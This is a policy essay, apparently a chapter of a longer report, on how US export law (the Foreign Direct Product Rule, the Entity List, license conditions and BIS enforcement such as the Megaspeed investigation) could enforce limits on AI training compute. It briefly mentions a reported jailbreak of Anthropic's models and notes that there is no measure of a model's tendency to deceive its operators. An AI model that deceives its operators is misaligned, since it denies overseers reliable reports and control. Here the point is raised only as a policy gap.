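A cap on computing power would also have to bind companies outside the United States, many of which buy chips that never pass through an American port. The US government can do this mainly through the Foreign Direct Product Rule and the Entity List. Neither requires the consent of a company's home country.

### When a foreign-made product falls under US law

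The 25 percent test measures how much of a product's value is American. The Foreign Direct Product Rule depends instead on how the manufacturer made the product, so a chip with no American parts can still fall under it. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, section 734.9 of the EAR, contains several versions of the rule. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese vendor, counted eleven in October. A foreign-made item falls under a version only if it meets both that version's product test and its test of destination, use or parties.

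An item can meet the product test in two ways. It may be the "direct product" of American technology or software named in that version of the rule, such as a chip that engineers designed with controlled US software. Or it may come from a factory where an essential piece of equipment is the product of American technology. One such machine is enough, and testing equipment counts, so chips from a factory that bought nearly all its tools in Japan and the Netherlands could still meet the test because of one American etching machine.

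The other test depends on where the item is going, what it is for, or who is involved in the sale. It generally applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, the relevant facts.

An item that meets both tests is subject to the EAR, but the seller may not need a license. The seller has to work through the same questions as the server maker in Texas, starting with the item's classification and destination. To help the seller, a supplier can sign a certificate stating that its product would fall under the EAR if it went to a restricted place or party. BIS provides a model certificate but does not require one.

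### From Huawei to chip factories

The government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but foreign factories could still make chips that Huawei had designed. In 2020 BIS closed that gap by adding footnote 1 to the list. Under the footnote, foreign goods made with specified US technology or tools become subject to the EAR when Huawei is a party to the sale, or when the goods will go into something that Huawei makes or buys. BIS (2022) later moved the footnote's text into section 734.9 with the other versions of the rule.

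The Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021. The hard drive maker Seagate kept selling to Huawei after its two main rivals, including Toshiba of Japan, had stopped, and in 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

BIS wrote two more versions of the foreign direct product rule in October 2022, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, because many of the chips it was restricting were made outside the United States. The advanced-chip version at first covered goods bound for China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended it to many more countries, and section 734.9 also came to cover sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China. The AI Diffusion Rule then extended the destination test worldwide. Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026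 rule kept this change while removing most of the Diffusion Rule.

By late 2024 BIS had found that Chinese chip factories were buying foreign machines in place of American ones. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore extended the product test to machines that merely contain a chip made with US tools. BIS said American tools are so common in chip factories that exporters can presume any chip was made with at least one. A single chip anywhere in a machine is now a red flag that the new test may apply. Allen and Goldston conclude in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) that effectively every chip now counts as American for this purpose.

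| Version | Foreign-made goods | Destination or party |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1 (2020) | Any item made with specified US technology or tools | Huawei and other companies with this footnote |
| Footnote 4 (2022) | Any item made with a slightly longer list of US technology or tools | Listed companies with this footnote, such as Cambricon |
| Advanced chips (2022) | Chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090 and similar items | China at first, now worldwide |
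| Chipmaking machines (2024) | Certain advanced machines made with US technology, or containing chips made with US tools | Macau and Country Group D:5 |
| Footnote 5 (2024) | A wider range of chipmaking equipment, on the same test | Listed companies involved in making advanced chips |

The December 2024 versions generally exempt shipments from a list of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. BIS explained that the governments on the list belong to the multilateral export control regimes and can control the machines under their own laws. The exemption does not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in one of those countries. Another country can get similar treatment for machines bound for China by adopting equivalent controls. South Korea was not on the list, so its companies needed American permission for sales that their Japanese competitors could make under Japanese law.

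The exemption applies only to chipmaking equipment. According to TIMEWELL, a company in Japan is not exempt if it ships an advanced AI chip or sells to a company with footnote 1 or 4.

### A chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a British company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 8,000. A foundry in Taiwan makes it, and the British company sells 500 of the chips to a data center in Thailand. The chips go straight from Taiwan to Thailand.

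The chip is above the 4,800 threshold, so it falls under 3A090. The foundry uses American machines, so the chip meets the product test. The destination test is now worldwide, so Thailand meets it. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR, even though the designer, foundry and buyer are all non-American.

Thailand is one of the five countries that the November 2026 rule added, so the shipment needs a license. If the buyer were in Chile, the destination would not trigger a license requirement, but the chips would still be subject to the EAR. The seller and anyone who later resold the chips would have to check the Entity List and find out whether the data center planned to rent computing power to Chinese firms.

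The foundry has duties too. In 2024, a component that TSMC had made for another customer was found inside one of Huawei's AI processors. BIS (2025) then set out what foundries and packaging companies must check before they ship. They must presume that certain advanced chips are data center chips under 3A090 unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer, or they can show otherwise by a permitted route. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule narrowed those routes, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

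The foundry complies because it needs American machines, spare parts and software, and BIS could cut off all three without having any officials in Taiwan. A company that needed none of these and had no customers in the United States would have little reason to obey.

### The Entity List

The Entity List targets companies directly. To list a party under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* (section 744.11 of the EAR), BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has been involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

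The regulation gives five examples of such activities, which it calls illustrative, including supporting terrorism and obstructing an American inspection. A company can also end up on the list through no fault of its own. If a foreign government keeps refusing to let American officials check on a company, BIS may list the company because it cannot tell whether the company is complying. But BIS cannot list a "U.S. person", a term that covers American companies.

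The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to list. Commerce chairs it, and the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury take part. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single member can block removal, though officials can take a disagreement to a higher level. A listed company can ask for removal by arguing that it has stopped the conduct that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk.

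Once BIS lists a company, suppliers need a license for whatever items the entry specifies, which is often everything subject to the EAR, including office laptops. License exceptions are unavailable unless the entry allows them. BIS can also list an address, which covers every company using it. A listing does not freeze the company's money or stop Americans from buying its products. In September 2025 BIS extended listings to companies owned by listed companies, but in November it suspended the change until 9 November 2026.

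In practice, suppliers often stop selling items they could still legally sell. One commenter on the October 2022 rule warned that even large foreign companies would "over-comply" because they couldn't follow the details. Over-compliance extends a listing's effect beyond its text but also makes that effect less predictable.

BIS has used the list against companies from friendly countries. In November 2021 it added NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus spyware can take over a phone. BIS said NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it to target officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. It listed NSO under the general foreign policy wording of section 744.11, which did not mention human rights until 2023. NSO was not helping a rival army, and Israel's defense ministry licensed its exports. Within weeks of the listing, the rating agency Moody's warned that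 NSO might default on its debts.

BIS has added AI developers to the list for more traditional reasons. In January 2025 it added Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of language models, saying that its research advanced China's military modernization. Zhipu disputed this. It kept releasing models and went public in Hong Kong a year later. Being on the list probably hurt Zhipu less than it hurt NSO, because BIS already restricted sales of advanced chips to every company in China and Zhipu could fall back on Chinese suppliers and customers.

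### Listing a laboratory for training too large a model

Suppose the United States and several other countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Brazil has not signed the agreement, and a laboratory there that owns 30,000 H100s begins a larger run.

BIS could probably add the company to the Entity List. Training a large model is not among the regulation's five examples, but those examples are not exhaustive, and BIS could cite the Act's clauses on international commitments as its purpose. The closest precedent is NSO, which BIS listed for spreading a dangerous product, though NSO's customers used the product to do deliberate harm. The regulation does not require intent, and its provision on uncooperative governments shows that BIS can list a company that has done nothing wrong. Without an agreement the case would be weaker, because BIS would have to explain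 why a training run that is legal in both Brazil and the United States was contrary to American foreign policy.

Evidence is the harder problem, because BIS would need specific facts about a computation inside a private building, and the laboratory might have the only records. BIS could also use licensing. Since November 2026 most buyers in Brazil have needed a license for new advanced chips, and BIS could issue those licenses on the condition that nobody uses the chips for runs above the limit. Breaking that condition would be a violation, and obstructing an inspection is already a ground for listing.

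A listing's effect would depend heavily on its timing. At 35 percent of peak speed, 30,000 H100s would need about three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so a laboratory with that many would be hurt by losing access to more. A laboratory that already had 100,000 could finish in 11 months. It would keep those chips after a listing, and the main effect would be to make repairs, software updates and the next generation of hardware harder to get. BIS could add footnote 4 to the listing, which would also cut the laboratory off from chips made abroad with American technology. The text of footnote 4 does not limit it to Chinese companies.

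The laboratory could also try to rent computing power. A listing does not clearly cover this, and the November 2026 data center control applies only to customers from Macau or Group D:5, so a listed Brazilian laboratory might lawfully rent 100,000 chips from an American cloud company. BIS would have to write a new end-use control to prevent that. BIS also can't list an American laboratory, so it would have no equivalent sanction if one exceeded the limit, and other signatories would surely notice the difference.

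### What China can make for itself

The Foreign Direct Product Rule formally covers Chinese chips too, because Chinese foundries use American machines, many of which they bought before the controls. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked violating the EAR. That warning may deter a bank in Malaysia from buying them, but it does little to deter a Chinese foundry that BIS has already cut off and whose government wants the chips.

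The main question is therefore how many chips China can produce. Estimates vary widely and quickly go out of date. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By September, Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, a 910C has about three quarters of an H100's TPP, so 600,000 of them would equal roughly 450,000 H100s. Running as one cluster at 35 percent of peak, they could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 73 days. Kessler's 200,000 chips would take about seven months.

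A developer would find it hard to use that many chips in one run, and poor software or failing parts would slow the run down. Even so, if either figure is roughly right, withholding American chips could not stop China from reaching 10²⁷ operations in a single run. It could still limit how many runs of that size Chinese companies make and how many people they serve.

Some imports still matter to Chinese production of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. BIS added controls on this memory in December 2024, and Allen and Goldston report that the controls covered South Korean memory even when it shipped from South Korea. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on cutting-edge chips.

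Delays in enforcement weaken such controls. Japan and the Netherlands announced restrictions on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce its restrictions until July, and the Netherlands did not until September. Allen and Goldston cite a *Financial Times* analysis that found China imported $5 billion of this equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months a year earlier.

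### What allied governments could do themselves

The United States could rely less on applying its rules abroad if other chipmaking countries adopted matching controls. Allen and Goldston surveyed the export laws of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They found that these governments can generally restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines, even items that no multilateral regime covers. The Netherlands did this in 2023 under an article of EU law that lets member states act for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment under a 1949 trade act.

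None of these governments has a meaningful equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The European Union and its members have no Entity List, so they must use sanctions to target a company. Japan's list covers only parties involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Apart from some measures in Taiwan, none has restricted advanced chipmaking for the whole of China. Unlike BIS since October 2022, they do not treat their citizens' work on Chinese chip production as help with weapons.

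Those gaps can defeat a control. In 2019 Japan began requiring licenses to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese companies then moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which Japanese law did not prevent. If a country limited chip exports for safety but not what its companies made abroad, those companies could respond the same way.

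The multilateral regimes are too slow to fill the gap. Adding an item to the Wassenaar list requires the agreement of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out measures against any particular state or group of states. That would hinder another chip control aimed at China. It would be less of an obstacle to a safety limit that applied to every country, though members would still have to agree on the limit.

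Allen and Goldston conclude that allies have done less because of limited willingness and enforcement capacity, as well as missing legal powers. A safety rationale might persuade some governments that suspect American controls are meant to protect American business. However, the laws Allen and Goldston surveyed cover exports, so, like ECRA, they would let a government block chip sales to a reckless laboratory abroad but not stop one at home.

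### Objections and imitation

Governments dislike having another country's agency license their companies' sales. The December 2024 exemption was partly a concession to this, but it also put pressure on countries without equivalent controls by keeping them under the American rule. That pressure has since grown. The Vanguard USA reports that under the November 2026 rule, Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations.

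China has responded with threats and similar laws. When the Netherlands moved closer to the American position, China's ambassador said the move would "not be without consequences". Allen and Goldston count at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that add tools of economic pressure. China can now apply its export controls outside its borders, and an October 2024 regulation created an equivalent of the Entity List. Its catch-all control covers any use that might endanger its "national security or national interests", which is at least as loosely worded as anything in ECRA.

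A year later China used these powers. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licenses for some products containing tiny amounts of its rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronics. It suspended the rule the following month as part of a trade truce with the United States.

Applying US rules abroad can both help and hinder AI safety. If the United States can punish a Brazilian laboratory for breaking a limit that Brazil never accepted, China can claim the same right over a laboratory in California, and China controls materials that chipmakers need. Companies subject to conflicting US and Chinese laws may have to choose which to break. In 2021, China adopted rules that let its government order companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers improper.

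### Replacing an agreement or enforcing one

Unilateral controls could partly substitute for an international agreement in countries that depend on imported chips. The United States could probably keep a laboratory in Brazil, Thailand or the Gulf states from assembling a very large cluster without its government's agreement. The January 2025 limits on tier 2 countries were based on this assumption. The controls would work only as long as the best chip factories rely on American tools and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan don't let their companies supply what the United States restricts. The United States would also have to act before a laboratory bought its chips, and limit foreign customers' access to American cloud services.

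US export controls cannot replace an agreement with China. China probably makes enough chips to train very large models, and it can retaliate. Export controls also cannot limit American laboratories, which have the most computing power. A worldwide cap would therefore require both the US and China to accept limits at home.

If the US and other countries signed an AI safety agreement, American export law would help enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could refuse chips to countries that stayed out and add foreign companies that broke the agreement to the Entity List. This penalty would be more credible if other signatories cut off the same companies, though several would have to pass new laws to do so.

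The signatories would also have to find out who was cheating. BIS can ask to inspect American chips abroad, but it needs the host government to let inspectors in. If that government refuses, BIS can list the company but will still not know what the company trained.

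## Whether the Commerce Department can run a safety regime

BIS has difficulty finding out what a foreign company has trained, and it would still have that difficulty in any safety regime. Supporters of using export law correctly point out that BIS already issues licenses, investigates violations and can act within hours. But it built its system to learn who has a chip and where it is. To run a safety regime, it would also need to know what the chip's owner does with it and how dangerous the results are.

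### What a license can demand

BIS can attach conditions to a license, and several that it has written since 2024 look something like safety duties.

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began approving some foreign data center operators in advance, to encourage what its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* calls "responsible use" of advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule expanded the program and required operators to meet security standards, report regularly and limit training runs in return for larger chip allowances. The security standards protected chips and model weights from theft and diversion but did not cover how models behaved. A November 2026 rule abolished the program, but Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had already been imposing many of the same requirements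 deal by deal.

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China sets more conditions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The exporter must have the chips tested, describe the physical security of the buyer's building, list remote users from China and seven other places, and certify that the buyer will screen its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also vouch that weights trained on the chips will not go to anyone the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. That condition lets BIS use the hardware license to regulate what happens to a model, even though it has no export control on the weights themselves.

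The November 2026 rule relies more on suppliers. Suppliers that ship without a license must find out how a foreign data center checks its customers and warn the recipient in writing that it may need BIS's permission to change how it uses the chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that exporters who use the exemption for American-owned buyers in the five newly restricted countries must report to BIS every month.

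Some of these conditions would adapt to safety more easily than others:

| Safety duty | Closest existing condition | Could a license carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model weights | January rule's limits on who may receive them | Yes, with little change |
| Keep training runs below a limit | Diffusion Rule's restriction on approved operators | Yes, but BIS would need records of how the chips were used |
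| Report accidents | November rule's monthly reports | Yes, if the data center reports instead of the exporter |
| Test models before release | January rule's laboratory tests of chips | Only as a promise about a model that does not exist yet |

BIS's knowledge falls far short of what it would need to enforce the limit on training runs. For example, it might license 20,000 H200s to a company in Malaysia on the condition that nobody uses them for a run above 10²⁶ operations. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so at 35 percent of peak speed the cluster could finish such a run in about five and a half months. An inspector who counted the chips would learn that the company could break the condition, but not whether it had. To find out, BIS would need the operator's records of each job and some way to tell whether the operator had altered them.

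The monthly reports would not work for incident reporting because they come from exporters, who know what they sold and to whom but not whether a model misbehaved in testing months later. BIS would have to require the data center or the developer to report incidents, and accept that a company with something to hide might not do so.

Model evaluation fits worst because BIS has the most influence just before the chips leave, when nobody has trained anything on them. BIS could keep some of that influence by licensing the chips in batches and withholding the next batch until the developer submits its test results. That would work on a developer that is still growing, much as the Entity List does. But while the January rule's laboratories use agreed engineering methods to measure processing speed and memory bandwidth, no comparable test shows that a model is safe to release.

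BIS has struggled to verify even the chips themselves. It had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance threshold, and that customers could lie about their designs. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts could even bar the foundry from examining the design files. BIS concluded that controls work better when they use "verifiable technical metrics", such as the transistor count, but nobody has an equivalent metric for a model's tendency to deceive its operators.

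The January conditions are especially hard to check because the chips will be in China, which would have to let American inspectors in. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the January change raises immediate questions about enforceability.

### Who decides that a model is dangerous

In July 2026, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee pressed Jeffrey Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models. He said that this work belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, S&P Global reported. The Center, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models that developers agree to share. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement standards for industry.

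This division of labor makes sense because the Center has people who know how to test models and BIS has the legal power to act on what they find. But the EAR do not require BIS to obtain a finding from the Center before it restricts a model, and they set no threshold for how dangerous the model has to be. Kessler's answer also left unclear whether the Center had examined the jailbreak that Amazon reported or had only assessed the models in general.

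The Departments of State, Defense and Energy have expertise that the Center lacks. Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and Defense knows what a foreign military would find useful. They take part when a company applies for an ordinary license. BIS has nine days to decide the application or refer it to these departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If the agencies disagree, the application goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce official, makes the decision. An agency that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members, and finally to the President. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, but some delays don't count toward that limit, such as time BIS spends waiting for an inspection abroad.

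Is-informed letters skip these steps because, according to Kessler, they need no formal sign-off from the other three departments. BIS can therefore send one quickly, and in an emergency few people would want to wait 90 days. But a letter can also take a model away from every foreign user without the review that one shipment of chips to Vietnam would get.

The Anthropic episode also ended without interagency review. A company that receives such a letter can apply for a license, and the other departments would normally see the application. Instead, Lutnick lifted the requirement himself, first for selected users and then for everyone. A safety regime could keep the speed of these letters and add the review afterwards, by making a letter lapse unless the other departments confirmed it within a few weeks. ECRA would not prevent BIS from adopting that rule, but does not require it.

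### Staff, money and speed

BIS is a small agency. In the last years of the Biden administration it had roughly 500 staff, handled about 40,000 license applications a year and kept about a dozen export control officers abroad. It has since begun hiring more agents and overseas officers with a $44 million budget increase for fiscal year 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). For 2027 it has asked for $215 million more. Avellar and Grunewald considered its $450 million request too small. If the $215 million is part of that request, the current budget is about $235 million.

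Most of the new money would go to enforcement, whose budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million. Miller & Chevalier expect the increase to more than double the size of the enforcement team and add specialized engineers. Engineers who can tell a relabeled H200 from a gaming chip would help enforce any compute cap, but they would not necessarily know how to evaluate a language model, so a safety regime would need a separate funding increase for the Center.

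Miller & Chevalier report that BIS processed license applications more slowly on average in 2025 and the first half of 2026, amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown. The November rule will add to the workload, because most buyers of advanced chips in five more countries now need licenses and BIS has promised to consider them case by case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), reviewers must weigh the effectiveness of each country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS. Requiring them to judge the buyer's safety practices as well would slow each application further.

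BIS also added no parties to the Entity List in the first half of 2026, after adding 143 in 2025, the last of them in October. By July that was the longest gap between additions since 2008, according to a CSIS count that S&P Global cited. Staffing probably explains only part of the gap, since BIS suspended its rule on listed companies' subsidiaries during trade talks with China.

When BIS does pursue a large company, it can impose heavy penalties. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment it had sent from the United States to South Korea for assembly and testing and then on to a listed customer. The company had concluded that the machines were foreign-made by using a legal test that does not appear in the EAR. The fine was twice the value of the transactions, the most the law allows. In June the German company Bosch paid about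 $36 million over sales to Huawei, which BIS blamed partly on Bosch's failure to keep up with a Foreign Direct Product Rule from 2020.

Those cases should worry a company that plans to stay in business, but they came years after the conduct, and Bosch had reported itself. A fine can deter careless exporters even if it comes six years later, but a safety regime has to catch a dangerous training run before it finishes.

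Rep. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked Kessler whether lawmakers should look harder at BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Four months later, BIS issued one of its broadest chip rules.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers in Malaysia, is the best recent test of how BIS handles a suspicious buyer. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces the company to 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road set up an offshore unit. Drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, Shilov writes that Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly rented them to Chinese companies or sent them on to China.

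In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of publishing a timeline of their inquiry. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing signs that chips might have been diverted. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

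The joint statement announced no charges and, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), did not identify the regulations that Megaspeed might have broken. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired lawyers to investigate internally.

The case is harder than it looks because it depends on who owned Megaspeed. Before November 2026, shipments of these chips to Singapore or Malaysia generally needed a license only if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country. If 7Road still controlled Megaspeed, the sales needed licenses from the start. If it did not, Nvidia could sell to Megaspeed freely, and the government would have to prove that chips had gone to China or that Chinese companies were the main users. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. An investigator would need ownership records, shipping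 records and the data centers' customer lists, possibly from three countries.

Even the refusal to sell may not have worked. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. Nvidia says that the Commerce Department gave it permission. Either one part of the department was approving shipments to a company that another part was investigating, or Nvidia is wrong and the "no sell" list failed to stop shipments to a subsidiary.

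In a letter to Lutnick, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A criminal investigation can justify holding back, because a public listing warns the target. But BIS could have written to suppliers privately, as it did with Nvidia over China in 2022 and with Anthropic over its models.

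The delay would matter more under a limit on training runs. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, $2 billion buys about 50,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over two months. The government had been looking at Megaspeed for at least 22 months when it published the timeline. In that time, a company could have trained a forbidden model several times over, even though Commerce already knew something was wrong.

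The inquiry showed that BIS can notice an unusual buyer, get a manufacturer's records and arrange an inspection with a cooperative government. According to the joint statement, the first lead came from the department's own monitoring. Nvidia also cut off its customer without a public order, which suggests that a safety regime could get quick results by working through the few companies that make the chips. Those companies lose revenue each time they refuse a sale, so BIS would have to check on them too.

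### Smuggling and location checks

According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. In one of them, workers at warehouses in the United States allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on H100s and H200s with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan" (Savov, *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*).

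Nobody knows how many AI chips get past the controls. Researchers at the think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be nearly three times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India to buy over three years. The range is wide because the estimate relies on news reports, resale listings and similar traces. BIS admitted in its 2025 rule on foundries that its controls had "not entirely prevented" diversion.

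In comments to BIS, CNAS (2024) proposed combining a chip registry with random inspections. With a registry, BIS could pick 200 of a buyer's chips at random and ask to see them, instead of waiting for a tip. If the buyer had diverted 5 percent of its chips and could not predict the sample, an inspector would almost certainly find some missing. But fake servers like those in the Super Micro case would fool an inspector who only read serial numbers, so inspectors would also have to verify each chip's identity electronically.

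Neither of the 2026 rules requires chips to report their location, though the Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power use is a useful cross-check, because an operator that claims to run 50,000 chips but draws only enough electricity for 10,000 may be misreporting the number.

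Location checks would help with half of the Megaspeed allegations. A tracker should have shown any chips that went from Malaysia to China, but it would have shown nothing wrong if the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies used them over the internet. For safety, knowing a chip's location helps to enforce a cap on how many chips a country holds, but gives no information about a training run.

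### Who directs the agency

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed its November 2026 rule, which is an odd thing for an agency to say. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. NPR notes that the administration had resisted such controls until a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, which led Nvidia's chief executive to resign that November.

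ECRA gives its powers to the President, who may tell Commerce what to write, so the arrangement is not obviously unlawful. It may even help a safety measure, since the White House could overrule a department that cared more about sales. But haste may have introduced an inconsistency. Katten points out that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, while BIS's introduction says that data centers already serving them will need a license after 90 days.

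A President can also push the other way. A regulator whose rules come from the White House will be about as strict as the White House wants at the time. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a *New York Times* report alleging that Lutnick tried to weaken the chip restrictions. The report also says that a client of the financial firm he used to run will operate a Malaysian data center expected to serve a Chinese technology giant. The joint statement on Megaspeed, by contrast, praises his department's work.

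Even without such allegations, Commerce would have mixed motives as a safety regulator, because its job includes promoting American business. In announcing the November rule, BIS repeated that the United States is committed to "the global adoption of American technology". The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That commission's members serve fixed terms, and the President cannot ordinarily replace them over a policy disagreement. Neither BIS nor the Center whose judgments it would rely on has such protection.

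## Whether a statutory basis lasts longer than an executive order

ECRA stays in force until Congress repeals it, while a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. People who want to use export law for safety cite this difference because BIS takes its direction from the White House, and a new president can change that direction. But the Act mostly gives officials powers they can choose whether to use, and almost everything an exporter has to obey comes from those choices.

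### What it takes to undo a control

The government can undo an export control at four levels. Only Congress can repeal the *statute*, and it needs either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. BIS can undo a *regulation* by publishing another one in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It can undo a *license or letter* by writing to the company again. It can also reverse the *decision to enforce* by instructing its own staff, which leaves the regulation unchanged but means that nobody who breaks it is punished.

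A failure at one layer, such as licensing or enforcement, is enough to defeat an export control. If the regulations require a license for a chip but Commerce grants every application, the chips still go abroad. If Commerce tells its agents to ignore the requirement, exporters can ship the chips without applying.

ECRA requires few controls. Commerce must refuse licenses that would materially help someone build certain weapons, and must restrict emerging technologies once the interagency process has identified them. The Act does not require a license for an H100 or for model weights. It allows officials to impose controls on them and to lift those controls.

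### The act that lapsed

Before ECRA, the main export control statute was the Export Administration Act of 1979, which had an expiry date. Congress repeatedly let it lapse because members who wanted tighter controls and members who wanted easier trade could not agree on a replacement. Between August 1994 and August 2018 the Act was in force for only about nine months, from November 2000 to August 2001.

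The controls continued anyway, because presidents declared the lapse a national emergency and kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The last such declaration was Executive Order 13222, which President George W. Bush issued on 17 August 2001. An emergency of this kind ends after a year unless the President renews it, so Bush, Obama and Trump renewed this one every August until ECRA became law on 13 August 2018. ECRA then carried over the existing regulations.

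The long lapse weakened enforcement. Until 2007 the emergency law capped criminal fines at $50,000, while the 1979 Act had allowed $1 million or more. Commerce's agents lost the police powers that the Act had given them and had to work as deputies of the US Marshals. Still, exporters needed licenses throughout. Because both parties wanted export controls, an executive order kept the system running for almost 17 years under three presidents, longer than any AI control has lasted.

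ECRA removed one weakness. Under the old arrangement, a president could have ended the whole system by not signing the notice that renewed it each August. Now a president would have to either persuade Congress to repeal the law or publicly dismantle the regulations.

### Three executive orders on AI

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed his main order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act to require reports to Commerce from companies developing models with more than 10²⁶ training operations. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days after that, he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*.

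Biden's reporting duty also rested on a statute, but it still ended when Trump revoked the executive order. BIS had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports a regular requirement, but had not finished it when Trump took office. A finished regulation would have remained in effect after the revocation, though BIS could later have repealed it or stopped enforcing it.

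Trump signed his AI executive order on 2 June 2026, after cancelling a plan to sign a nearly identical draft on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026).

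The June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking skills and a voluntary scheme for developers to share the strongest models early. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* highlights the order's clause against mandatory licensing, but that clause limits only the order itself. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used ECRA to impose a license requirement on Anthropic's models. The order places no duty on developers, so a later president who revoked it would not lift any requirement on them.

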